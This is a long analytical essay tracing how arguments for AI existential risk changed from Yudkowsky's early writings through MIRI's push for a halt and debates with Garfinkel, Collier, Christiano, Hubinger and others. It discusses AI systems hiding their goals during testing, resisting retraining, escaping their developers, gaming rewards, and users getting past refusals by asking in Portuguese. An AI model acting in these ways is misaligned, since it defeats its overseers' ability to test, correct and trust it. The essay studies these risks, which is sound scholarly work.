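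Yudkowsky opposed regulation mainly because he expected the rules to be wrong. He thought legislators would choose whatever sounded safest, probably "nonoverridable" laws like those Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, and would treat the AI's ability to correct its own goals as a loophole. Even a good rule would be hard to enforce, because a court can't check whether programmers have deceived themselves about their own reasons as easily as an inspector can check whether a self-copying device encrypts its blueprint. He compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write well-organised code, which would mostly produce code that looked well organised.

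A review board would help only if there were so many leading projects that at least one was less competent than the board. Yudkowsky preferred to trust that the most advanced projects would have the best researchers. This was optimistic, because people can be excellent at building AI and still careless about its goals. By 2004 he was more worried about "brilliant young well-intentioned university AI researchers" than about terrorists.

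In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy called for relinquishment. Yudkowsky objected that no "we" existed that could carry it out, and that if humanity were united enough to give up AI, it could more easily end world hunger. He argued that even if the United States and most other countries banned AI, chips would keep improving until a country outside the ban could build one, then a faction, and finally "a lone hacker in a basement". He challenged advocates to get rid of nuclear weapons first, as a test case.

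He thought fear of AI made people choose badly between risks. In his example, one plan has a 5% chance of avoiding all danger and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk of catastrophe, while the other has a definite 20% risk. People might prefer the first plan, even though its total risk is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, more than four times as high.

Selective support meant choosing the technology one wants to arrive first and speeding up its development. Supporters could begin at once, without winning a majority. The policy also amounted to supporting the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky openly said, which is a reason to read his case against the alternatives with some care.

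Much of that case rested on AI becoming cheap to build. So far, the most capable trained systems have needed large data centres of specialised chips, which governments can find much more easily than a programmer in a basement. In this respect a ban is easier to enforce now than he expected, though the argument may become stronger again if training gets cheaper.

### What received less attention

In his 2001 tables, Yudkowsky told designers to prepare for many AIs, but he mostly treated a world with many AIs as a hazard. He doubted that a group of AIs would be more trustworthy than one well-designed AI. People in groups can correct one another's selfish errors, but he thought a designed mind need not have those errors.

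As part of his case for the Sysop, he also argued that a world of independent superintelligences would not last. If people kept creating them, one would eventually be an aggressor. If each new AI had a 1% chance of being one, the chance of at least one aggressor would be 63% after a hundred AIs and 95% after three hundred. He gave little thought to whether the earlier AIs might jointly restrain a newcomer.

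Yudkowsky spent a few pages on gradual deployment, describing AIs of roughly human ability with ordinary jobs, such as a nanotechnology researcher that refuses to work on weapons or an advertising system that won't target people with cigarette ads. He expected them to make society more altruistic. But he added in a footnote that such an AI would become superintelligent on a fast enough computer, which he was ignoring for the sake of the scenario. He also discussed asking an AI to slow its own rise, but warned that a long delay would let a careless project overtake it.

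Yudkowsky explicitly ranked misuse below loss of control. When people asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda built an AI, he answered that it would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He meant that terrorists would lose control of their machine just as a company would, and that a company would probably build one first. This argument assumes that the first powerful AI is uncontrollable, so it doesn't apply to weaker systems that do roughly what their users ask, where misuse matters most.

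Despite the slogan "Get it right the first time", the early texts did discuss learning from mistakes. Yudkowsky proposed "wisdom tournaments", in which programmers would test copies of an AI's decision-making with false information, deliberate bugs and half its mind switched off. He also expected programmers to adjust CEV for years before they relied on it. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that learning how to reduce the risks would become easier as advanced AI came closer, and they called for research on international cooperation and avoiding arms races. But all this learning had to happen before the takeoff. They didn't expect people to survive a serious failure afterwards, so they had no plan for learning from one.

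### How MIRI came to seek a halt

MIRI moved away from its theoretical agenda in stages. In 2017 it began a programme that involved much more engineering, and in December 2020 Soares announced that the programme had largely failed. In 2023, after ChatGPT had made the public and politicians more willing to discuss extinction, MIRI prioritised policy and public communication.

In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI said it was "increasingly pessimistic" that humanity would work out in time how to make AI systems pursue what people intend (the alignment problem). It had become relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development "for a very long time". In its communications strategy that year, MIRI said its objective was to "convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". It still thought success unlikely, but considered its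 other options worse.

MIRI had thus adopted something close to the relinquishment that Yudkowsky had marked with a minus sign in 2001. In 2010 he and his colleagues still thought a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce, because AI offered such large benefits and competitive advantages. Those incentives remain, but MIRI now thinks less of the alternative, which was to build a safe AI first, because that plan would achieve little if nobody can make one safe in time.

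MIRI researchers now draft the kind of treaty that the institute once thought impractical. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, lists misuse and geopolitical instability as dangers alongside extinction from a misaligned machine. Like Yudkowsky in 2001, MIRI still warns people not to count on being able to pull the plug, and it argued in a recent memo that AI agents will probably soon be able to keep themselves running without human help. In another memo, updated in October 2026, MIRI collected statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures as evidence that China is willing to engage on global AI governance. These statements commit China to very little, but they bear directly on Yudkowsky's old objection that there was no "we" to make the decision.

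## Three views of the early case after deep learning

MIRI changed its plan much more than its forecast, even though developers now build a kind of AI that Yudkowsky had not expected to work. Other people who once found the early texts convincing now disagree with them more than MIRI does. Some think the argument lost most of its force when developers began training AI instead of designing it. Others still think people could lose control of the future to AI, but have replaced much of the reasoning.

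### If the argument depended on the design

Ben Garfinkel became interested in AI risk by reading *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book setting out the early argument at length. He found it quite convincing at the time. He later joined Bostrom's institute as a researcher and went through the argument step by step, which few sceptics had done.

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) described the usual disaster story, in which a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than anything else in the world. Its makers then give it a simple goal, which it pursues in ways they never intended. Garfinkel objected that machine learning roughly reverses this order, since developers start with a goal, or some way of giving feedback, and the system becomes more capable as it learns. He also doubted that machines would fail to learn human preferences just because nobody can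 state them precisely. Nobody can state precisely how to recognise a face or fly a helicopter either, but developers have trained machines to do both.

Garfinkel went into more detail two years later in an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. The early argument, he said, usually assumed a "brain in a box" scenario, in which AI systems stay narrow and fairly unimportant for years, and then, within perhaps a day or a month, somebody has one system with roughly the abilities of a person. That system then sets off the intelligence explosion. Writers had argued at length about the explosion but hardly at all about the system's sudden arrival.

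Garfinkel thought it more likely that AI would take on more tasks every year while individual systems gradually became more general. The first system able to do everything a person can do would then be much better than people at most things, and it would share the world with many other powerful systems. He put the chance of a very large jump below 10%, though he called the number somewhat made up. He thought there was at least a one in three chance that change would eventually become radically faster, but if it did, he saw a less than 5% chance that the transition would take two years or less.

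If progress is gradual, people can learn from failures that don't kill them. Garfinkel mentioned a simulated robot hand that developers were training to grasp an object. It learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. *Superintelligence* had warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI hides its real goals until it is strong enough to win. Garfinkel expected people to catch clumsier attempts at deception first. If an AI gets away with a lie 90% of the time, the chance that fifty separate lies all succeed is only about 0.5%.

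This calculation assumes that the lies succeed or fail independently. But copies of one model have the same weights, so a lie that fools the developers once may fool them every time. Garfinkel also acknowledged that people may see a problem and fail to solve it, and gave climate change as an example.

He also questioned whether anyone would build a very capable machine before working out how to give it the right goal. Suppose developers reward a simulated house-cleaning robot for reducing dust. It will throw out dusty valuables and tear open sofa cushions to reach the dust inside. The developers will notice this long before they have a "superintelligent dust destroyer", and they couldn't sell the robot anyway. To get a useful robot, they have to teach it what people care about, perhaps by letting it watch people clean or by rating its work. Progress on giving machines the right goals therefore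 limits how fast useful AI can arrive, so researchers are not simply racing to solve that problem before capable AI arrives.

Garfinkel saw a gap in this argument. Bad city planning is much harder to notice than a torn sofa. An AI that plans cities might learn goals good enough for people to start using it, but still wrong in ways they can't see.

Garfinkel's last objection was to the claim that most possible goals would make a powerful AI dangerous. Even if that is true, developers don't pick goals at random. If each of an aeroplane's 100 windows could be either open or shut, all of them would be shut in only one of about 10<sup>30</sup> arrangements, but manufacturers still build planes that way. The danger depends on whether the way people develop AI tends to lead them towards safe designs, and Garfinkel thought gradual progress and constant feedback made this likely. Thorstad later made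 a similar objection to theorems about power-seeking.

He compared his criticism to finding gaps in a mathematical proof, which doesn't make the theorem false, and he did not conclude that AI was safe. But he told Lempel and colleagues that his estimated chance of an existential catastrophe from an AI accident had fallen by roughly a factor of ten. He still recommended AI safety work to people well suited to it.

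Garfinkel had to argue mostly from how machine learning worked in general. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib could look at large language models when they wrote *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argued that the early writers had treated an AI's goal as something like a random draw from all possible goals. A language model, they said, learns by imitating human text, so both its reasoning and its goals should turn out roughly human.

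Goldstein and Salib add that language models have become excellent at reasoning without becoming maximizers. They find it hard to imagine Claude 4 or GPT-5 consuming the world to make sure it had fetched a user the right number of paperclips. Salib had also argued in 2024 that an AI might not want to build a more capable successor, because it couldn't be sure the successor would share its goals. The difficulty of keeping goals stable would then slow self-improvement, but only if the AI cares about the future and has a choice, and a developer could simply tell it to do the research.

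Goldstein and Salib still see two serious dangers. The first comes from training language models on problems that a computer can check, much as developers trained the game-playing program AlphaZero. A system that learns from results may develop strange methods and goals that no human text contains. The second is that even a fairly human AI could be dangerous, since people are dangerous to one another when they compete for scarce resources. Goldstein and Salib propose giving sufficiently capable AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and bring some kinds of lawsuit, so that people and AI systems have more to gain from peace. Hanson had similarly relied on property rights to protect people from machines.

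The argument from imitation is probably the best reason to expect trained AI to differ from a paperclip maximizer. But it depends on one method of training, and developers increasingly improve their models through later stages of training that reward results. So what Goldstein and Salib observed in the models of early 2025 may be a poor guide to later ones, as they warned.

### If only the illustrations were dated

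Yudkowsky was sceptical of neural networks for years and has admitted that this was a mistake, but he doesn't think it weakens his case. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, argue that deep learning makes the problem harder. *IABIED Book Review* quotes their prediction that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques".

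The book's second chapter is called "Grown, Not Crafted". Its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 2*, stresses how much modern AI differs from hand-written software.

Developers can reward a language model's good behaviour, but they can't correct its goal the way a programmer could correct the parcel robot's table. Training strengthens whatever in the network produced the rewarded behaviour. That might be something like concern for people, or a mix of drives that happened to produce the same behaviour in training. A more capable AI will have options that never came up in training, and the drives could then produce completely different behaviour. On this view, the early writers were too optimistic in one respect, because they assumed programmers could put a goal into the machine.

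The rest of the argument is largely the old one, that an AI with almost any goals would find power useful and people a possible threat. MIRI's statement of its case, *The Problem* (2025), adds that transistors can switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons can fire, so there is no reason to expect AI to stop at the level of the smartest people. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

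Yudkowsky and Soares's case no longer depends on several early assumptions. Part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of Sable, an AI that escapes from the company that trained it. Sable can't improve itself much, and it becomes vastly superintelligent only after people have lost power. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could also have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right day to act. They think it is hard to predict whether one dominant AI will emerge.

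In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that the reasons had changed but the conclusion had not. The book argues that AI will have alien values because developers grow it rather than craft it. But in 2006, she wrote, Yudkowsky assumed that people would craft AI and still expected alien values, because he thought its values would shift suddenly while it improved itself. If that is still the real reason, it hardly matters whether people grow or craft the first AI.

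Collier argued that the training method, if it matters, may count in favour of safety. Developers train the most capable systems on human writing, and the failures so far have had familiar motives. Chatbots, for example, flatter people because flattery keeps them coming back. The book's example of strange AI behaviour is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage and became angry when it failed. Collier compared Sydney to a jealous ex-girlfriend, which she didn't find very alien, and pointed out that developers had since made such open hostility very rare.

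Collier's history is a little unfair. By 2004 Yudkowsky was already warning about people who combine whatever works without understanding why, which describes growing an AI better than crafting one. But she is right that if misbehavior by trained systems counts as evidence for the argument, their good behavior must count against it. Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. He thinks the concern about strange, inhuman drives has "real force", but he is less worried by it than Yudkowsky and Soares are.

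Collier mainly objected that the argument still needs a sharp jump. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity will have only one chance to get a superintelligence right. She replied that people will have more than one if AI improves continuously, even fairly fast. The original version of her review called an intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows" and complained that the book barely defended it. Yudkowsky had also predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but she thought it had already spent plenty of time there.

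Max Harms, a novelist and MIRI researcher, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He agreed that MIRI had talked about an intelligence explosion for many years and that Yudkowsky still thinks one is at least somewhat likely. But he found that most of the book's main points would stand even if progress were slow. AI would still be opaque, for instance, and would still have reasons to seek power.

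Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid discovered so late that people have time for only one attempt to deflect it. Their experience with spacecraft helps, but a miss kills everyone. He argued that studying weaker AI can likewise teach developers a great deal, but doesn't give them experience with a system that could take over the world. He added that continuous progress can still be fast, and that developers were already seeing "a steady trickle of red flags" without changing course.

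Collier answered in a comment under the reply. She agreed that she had chosen the most extreme wording and that it was "not accurate", and her published review now refers to a fast takeoff instead of an intelligence explosion. She still thought the book's story made sense only with "a pretty radical discontinuity" between Sable and earlier systems. Sable thinks for sixteen hours one night and comes up with a working escape plan. Its new way of thinking also gets past the safeguards that had worked on its predecessors.

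Another commenter replied that Sable's thoughts were not new. In the book's telling, AI models had already thought in 2024 about avoiding retraining, and Sable was the first able to carry out such a plan. Collier saw a dilemma in this, because if Sable is just a stronger version of earlier models, then what people learned from those models' failures should help contain it.

The commenter answered that too, with an argument from the book. Companies trained their chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around this by asking in Portuguese. The companies had learned from earlier failures, but their fix covered only the cases they had trained on. Similarly, an AI that gradually starts to think in unfamiliar concepts could get past its safeguards without a great leap in ability.

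Collier also questioned whether any superintelligence could take over the world. Some of the necessary steps, such as engineering new organisms, might require slow experiments however clever the planner was. If so, AI could far surpass human experts and still be unable to defeat humanity alone, and the outcome would then depend on what people did. She agreed that building superintelligence carried an unacceptable risk, but objected to the claim that it was certain to kill everyone.

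Harms seems right that one irreversible failure is enough, whatever the speed. But the number of attempts matters less than how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones, and nobody knows how much will. Without some reason to think that very little will, the argument supports a serious risk of extinction rather than the near certainty in the book's title.

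### If the danger needed a new argument

Some researchers had stopped assuming a sharp jump in AI's abilities years before this exchange. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) identified three features of the case in *Superintelligence*: the danger comes from failing to give AI the right goals, AI's abilities increase in a sharp jump, and an existential catastrophe is therefore likely. The jump was supposed to explain how one system could overpower all the others, why developers couldn't proceed by trial and error, and why nobody would see weaker AIs try to deceive people and fail.

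The researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI's abilities but kept the problem of goals. They argued that AI with the wrong goals could take control of the future from humans even if it improved gradually. Others dropped the problem of goals too, and worried that people would misuse AI or that AI would make war between great powers more likely.

Deep learning was only part of the reason for this change. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel partly credited a 2018 post by Christiano against a fast takeoff, and saw no clear reason why somebody couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s. Garfinkel had also warned of "justification drift" in a 2018 talk. If a group's level of concern stays the same while its reasons keep changing, its members may be looking for ways to justify what they already believe. Such drift is a good reason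 to check the new arguments carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong.

Christiano's best-known version is "What failure looks like", a short post from March 2019. He started from the fact that trial and error works best for things people can measure. Police can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime, and companies can measure what customers say about their lives more easily than how well those lives are going. Powerful AI would become extremely good at improving such figures, if necessary by hiding problems from the people who check them. As more of the economy came to run this way, people would gradually lose the ability to notice and correct what was going wrong, even if no machine rebelled.

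In the second half of the post, Christiano considered systems that seek influence. Training tries out a huge number of ways to behave, and some of these may come from a system that has worked out that behaving well is the best way to gain influence. Such a system would do well in training and in its job. Once many of them had spread through the economy and the armed forces, a war or another crisis might cause them to fail or defect at the same time, and people would face many systems at once rather than a single dominant one.

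Hanson objected that the first half was an ordinary problem in economics. When people hire a doctor or a mechanic, they can't fully check the work, and the doctor may prescribe too many pills. But economists, he said, hadn't found that the problem gets worse when the doctor is cleverer. Christiano answered him, but the discussion didn't go much further, as Garfinkel complained to Lempel and colleagues. Hanson's point is fair, but patients are protected by medical boards, courts and other doctors about as clever as their own. The economic evidence comes from cases where nobody is much more intelligent than everyone else involved.

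Neither half of Christiano's post explains in detail how a network could come to want something. Evan Hubinger and four colleagues tried to do that in June 2019 in "Risks from Learned Optimization". A cleaning robot is one of their examples, and with a few invented numbers it shows how a goal can arise without anyone writing it:

1. The robot's network starts with random weights. The training program puts it in thousands of simulated flats, scores how clean each floor ends up, and adjusts the weights to raise the score.
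2. The network could learn a separate reaction to every situation, but there are too many situations. A network that predicts the results of its movements and picks the best one can also clean flats it has never seen, so training may favour it.
3. To pick the best result, the network needs some standard of what is good. That standard is in the weights too, and training keeps it only because it has led to high scores.
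4. More than one standard can do this. Suppose each training flat has 30 grams of dust, all of it on the floor. A robot that wants a clean floor and a robot that wants a full dust bag will both collect 30 grams. They get the same score, so the score gives the training program no reason to prefer one to the other.
5. Somebody buys the robot and puts it in a flat with a potted plant. If it wants a clean floor, it leaves the plant alone. If it wants a full bag, it vacuums up the soil.

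Researchers now call the last step goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system pursues, in new situations, a goal that merely happened to match the intended one during training. Training may even favor the wrong goal, because it can be simpler. Garfinkel gave the example of someone who wants to maximize human happiness. They would be foolish to work out the effect on the whole world each time they chose between a red shirt and a blue one, so they need simpler aims that usually lead to the same choice.

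Hubinger and colleagues thought a learned goal could also lead to deception under three conditions. The system has to care about what happens after the next change to its weights, understand that its developers will change it if it behaves badly, and expect that threat to end eventually. A robot that wants a full bag would then leave plants alone while anyone was testing it, so its good behaviour would not show the developers which goal it had. Omohundro had also expected machines to protect their goals, but he thought they would first rewrite themselves to make those goals explicit. The network Hubinger and colleagues describe only has to understand its situation.

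The training signal can also be wrong. Holden Karnofsky, in *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity?* (2022), pointed out that the people who rate an AI's answers are sometimes confused or misinformed. They will punish some true answers and reward some convincing false ones, and so unintentionally train the AI to deceive them. This helps answer Garfinkel's point about the aeroplane windows. If training tends to go wrong in a particular direction, bad goals could be likely even though nobody chooses goals at random.

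Garfinkel admitted that he didn't properly understand the idea of learned goals, but he raised several objections. Perhaps a network learns a crude substitute only because it can't yet represent the real goal, and with more training it would learn the right one. Developers could also train it in many different places, including some designed to expose the difference between the substitute and the real goal. In the robot's case, they could add some potted plants. This would work for any difference the developers thought of, though it would be less useful against a robot that recognised the test.

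Hubinger and colleagues, like Yudkowsky, compared training to evolution, which selected people for having children but left them wanting many other things. Christiano has called this a fairly weak analogy because developers can shape training on purpose. He thinks animal breeding is a closer one. If careful breeders had spent generations selecting people for friendliness, he would expect the result to be friendly, at least within the range of abilities that people have now. So people who think trained systems could have dangerous goals still disagree about whether they probably will.

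Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, tried to put the whole argument on a new footing in September 2020 with a series of essays called "AGI safety from first principles". He started from the observation that people control the Earth mainly because of their intelligence, and that they might become the second most powerful species if they built something more intelligent. He divided the argument into four claims:

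- People will build AI that is much more intelligent than they are.
- These systems will act on their own in pursuit of large-scale goals.
- Their goals will conflict with what people want.
- As a result, they will gain control of humanity's future.

None of these claims mentions a utility function or self-rewriting code. Ngo treated having goals as a matter of degree that depends on traits such as how far ahead a system plans, how consistent it is, and whether it cares about large-scale results. A system could have some of these traits without the others. He thought control would depend partly on how quickly AI improved, but also on how well people could understand it, how they restricted its use, and whether they could coordinate.

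Ngo's version is much easier to apply to a trained network than the early texts. It is also less conclusive, because each of its four claims has to be argued separately and developers can influence whether most of them turn out true. Garfinkel's main complaint in 2020 was that the newer arguments existed only in a few posts and papers, and he no longer believed the detailed older ones. He thought this was too little to justify spending millions of dollars or asking large numbers of people to change careers.

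### What happened to each assumption

The paperclip story assumes both that someone writes the machine's goal and that the goal is fixed from the start, but these are separate assumptions. According to a discussion in *Another argument against maximizer-centric alignment*, powerful agents might eventually behave much like expected utility maximizers without having a utility function when first switched on, which would give developers some time to teach them better values.

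In the table, "drops" means the writers either reject the assumption or don't need it. For Garfinkel, Goldstein and Salib, dropping an assumption weakens the case for catastrophe. The other writers think their case holds without the assumptions they drop.

| Early assumption | Garfinkel, Goldstein and Salib | Yudkowsky and Soares | Christiano, Hubinger and colleagues, Ngo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written goal | Drop it: goals and abilities develop together in training | Replace it with drives that nobody chose | Replace it with a goal that training kept because it scored well |
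| Goal fixed from the start | Drop it: developers can correct mistakes as they go | Replace it with goals that form in training and may look different in a more capable AI | Replace it with a learned goal that the system may later protect |
| Readable code | Drop it: the argument should start from how machine learning works | Replace it with unreadable weights, which make the AI harder to aim | Replace it with unreadable weights, which can hide a wrong goal |
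| Self-rewriting | Drop it: an AI may not trust its own successor | Keep it as a likely development, but not a necessary one | Drop it as a requirement |
| Fast takeoff | Drop it: Garfinkel thinks a large jump unlikely | Keep it as a real possibility, but not a necessary one, though Collier disagrees | Drop it: gradual progress can also end in loss of control |
| One winner | Drop it: many systems can help to keep one another in check | Drop it as a requirement: many AIs could also defeat humanity | Replace it with many systems that together hold most of the power |

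All three views reject the early picture of a machine with a written goal and readable code. They disagree on three questions of fact. The first is whether an AI that has learned what people want will also act on it, a question that became more pressing when Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that language models had made value specification much easier. The second is whether training produces goals that stay the same in new situations and that a system would try to protect. The third is whether AI systems that do AI research will speed it up so much that one system or company leaves all others behind before people have learned enough from the failures of weaker systems.

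## Does a machine that understands what we mean remove the danger?

Barnett's argument of 2023 reopened a dispute that began in a computer graphics magazine. Bill Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed to make machines safe by having them learn to recognise human happiness and then making that happiness what they value. Hibbard worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and expected people to build intelligent machines within about a hundred years. He didn't want to control them with rules like Asimov's, because every law is ambiguous, and he imagined "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He thought a learning machine needed something more like emotions, which reward some behaviour and discourage the rest. His plan had three steps:

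1. Simple machines learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Designers hard-wire the result into a more intelligent machine, so that human happiness strengthens whatever the machine has just done and unhappiness weakens it.
3. The machine also learns to predict people's future happiness, and those predictions become part of what it values.

Hibbard saw some of the ways this could go wrong. Suppose a machine maximizes the average happiness of ten people, nine of whom score 8 and one of whom scores 2. It can raise the average from 7.4 to 8 by killing the unhappy one. Hibbard therefore warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number, and suggested a mother's love for each of her children as a better model. He also thought it very dangerous to give a machine any values in its own interest, because people would not understand its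 thoughts well enough to resolve the conflicts.

### Smiley faces and tanks

Yudkowsky used this proposal in his 2006 draft chapter as an example of technical failure, in which a program runs exactly as written but doesn't do what its programmers think it does. He asked whether a network that had learned to recognise smiling people would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If it did, a superintelligence that took its values from that network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. The programmers would get no warning, because while the machine was weak it could produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work.

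He illustrated the problem with a story about the US Army. Researchers had 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it sorted the other half without a mistake. But when the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

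Yudkowsky mentioned in a footnote that he couldn't find a first-hand report of the tank story. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation that collects versions going back to 1992, concludes that it probably never happened. In some versions the network detects the angle of the shadows, in others how the film was developed, and sometimes it has to tell American tanks from Russian ones. The likely source is a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked about some early research at a conference in the 1960s. The researchers had chosen their photographs in a way that avoided the problem. The investigation accepts that networks sometimes learn the wrong feature, but finds that the story exaggerates the risk.

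The logical point doesn't depend on the story. A black-and-white picture of three dots by three can take 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 forms. If people label 100 of these as smiles or not smiles, each of the other 412 could still be classed as either, so 2<sup>412</sup> ways of sorting the pictures, or about 10<sup>124</sup>, agree with every label. Which of these the network ends up using depends on how it learns. The count doesn't show that the network will sort the pictures badly, just as the counts of possible goals that Thorstad criticised don't show which goals an AI will have.

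### Telling two things apart

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky's galaxy of smiley faces rested on contradictory assumptions, since the machine was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human one. Hibbard also complained that he had never proposed a network like the one in the tank story. He had proposed reinforcement learning, which he regarded as a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them.

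Yudkowsky answered that a network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same photographs, would also have learned to detect the weather instead of tanks. This mistake looks stupid only to someone who knows what the programmers wanted. If they had wanted a weather detector, they would have been just as dismayed to find that it had learned to spot tanks. The machine is the code, so it doesn't review the code as a set of instructions that it can hand back if something seems wrong.

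In a second message, Yudkowsky distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them as people would like. Any computer can tell two photographs apart by comparing their pixels, but nothing in a photograph marks it as a good example of a smile. He imagined a machine trained on three examples of smiles, with various dogs, cats, boats and a car as examples of non-smiles. The machine would then have to classify new smiles, galaxies, tiny factories and smiley faces. Counting the smiley faces as smiles or leaving them out would both fit its training examples.

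By then, Hibbard no longer wanted to hard-wire the recognition of happiness. In a 2004 paper, he proposed that one part of the machine keep learning what humans and their happiness are, rewarded by people's agreement, while another part learned how to act, rewarded by their happiness. Yudkowsky saw no important difference, because the machine could build tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!"

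Hibbard told Yudkowsky that people agree very widely on what a human is, that nobody thinks a molecular smiley face is one, and that people rely on such agreement whenever they talk to one another. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things the same way if its training rewarded agreeing with people.

The contradiction Hibbard saw goes away if the machine has two parts, as his original design did. One part recognises happiness and stays fixed, while the other plans and keeps improving. The planner could tell smiley faces from people and still make smiley faces, because the fixed part gives them a good score.

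Even a fairly good recogniser might not be enough. Suppose it gives 1 point for a smiling person and 0.01 for a smiley face, and the planner maximises the total. A trillion smiley faces would score 10 billion points, more than the 8 billion for eight billion smiling people. This result also requires the planner's goal to have no upper limit, as in the paperclip story. Hibbard had warned against simple totals and averages, but he hadn't worked out what to use instead.

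### Why the machine couldn't correct itself

Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College in New York State, sided with Hibbard several years later. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, he called this whole class of disaster stories logically incoherent. His main example was a machine told to make people happy that decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an essay version of the paper, he pointed out that most people would regard a human who proposed this as insane, and asked what sort of "intelligence" could include it. He argued elsewhere that a machine so confused about what people mean by happiness would also be confused about much else, such as which end of a weapon to point at an enemy, and so would never become powerful enough to be dangerous.

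Understanding what we mean would keep a machine from misreading its instructions, but it wouldn't help if the machine was built to pursue a different goal. A contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) made this point using Hume's law, the principle that no collection of facts about how things are can settle how they ought to be. Even an excellent planner with an accurate picture of the world needs a goal, which that picture can't supply.

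People might try to avoid the danger by telling the machine to do what they mean. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that programmers would have to build in that ability too, and that doing so was a serious technical challenge. If they defined "do what I mean" as making the programmer as satisfied as possible with the program, a superintelligence might rewrite the programmer's brain to achieve this.

MIRI's Rob Bensinger developed this answer in 2013 by considering when the goal has to be written. A superintelligence would know what its makers had meant, but they would have to write its goal while it was still a seed AI, which might be good at programming and know very little about people. Its later understanding wouldn't be available to help them. Once it did understand them, it would have no reason to change its goal. Bensinger thought AI might well learn to improve programs before it learned ethics,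 because a program's speed is easier to measure than the quality of a moral judgement.

The early argument allowed for a machine that understood people, but assumed the understanding would come too late to be useful. Language models reversed that order, since they could discuss right and wrong years before they could do much to stop their developers from retraining them.

### What Barnett thought had become easier

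Barnett accepted that knowing what people want is different from caring about it, and that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. His argument was about value specification, the task of stating what humans want in a form that a machine can use as its goal. He regarded this as a separate problem from both knowing and caring. A machine that knows people's values might lie about them or stay silent, so a specification has to be something that people can consult and could, in principle, connect to a machine as its goal.

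Barnett thought GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, came close to providing one. It could usually tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and it gave its judgments in plain English. It also tended to do what users meant when their wording was careless. Barnett claimed that MIRI had expected it to be hard both to specify human values and to make a machine care about them, and that specifying them now looked much easier. He didn't claim that GPT-4 itself cared about them.

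The older texts support Barnett on the history. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* concludes that human values are "complex and difficult to specify". In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a talk the following year, he gave the example of the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI, and explained that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett didn't expect language models to make mistakes of that kind for much longer.

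Yudkowsky had gone further in 2008, writing that the real problem of Friendly AI was "one of communication". He meant that no set of examples could convey the boundaries of a word like "good", because the future would contain cases nobody had yet thought of. He compared hopes of teaching goodness by example with the idea of making a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing games. People in the 1950s, he wrote, had wrongly believed that AI might be that simple.

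Networks have since become much better at this than he suggested. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo normally combined its networks with a search through possible moves. But one of the networks, playing without search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that ran 100,000 simulations for each move. That network had learned first from human games and then by playing against versions of itself. Unlike goodness, winning at Go is defined by a clear rule, so this result shows only that he underestimated how much a network can learn from examples.

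### The replies from MIRI's side

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict something as simple as what a person would approve of. In one of his stories about wishes, someone wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that kills her. His point in these stories, as in his objection to listing values, was that somebody has to get all the detail into the machine's goals, which is much harder than getting it into the machine's predictions.

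He still thought deep learning was bad news overall, but he counted language models as a small piece of good news, since a machine that thinks partly in English might be easier to supervise. He didn't want anyone to control a superintelligence with a model's predictions of what people would say about morality. He would rather give it aims like having a low impact on the world and accepting correction. He thought a model couldn't learn these aims from human text because people don't have such values. Another participant objected that people write about these ideas quite often.

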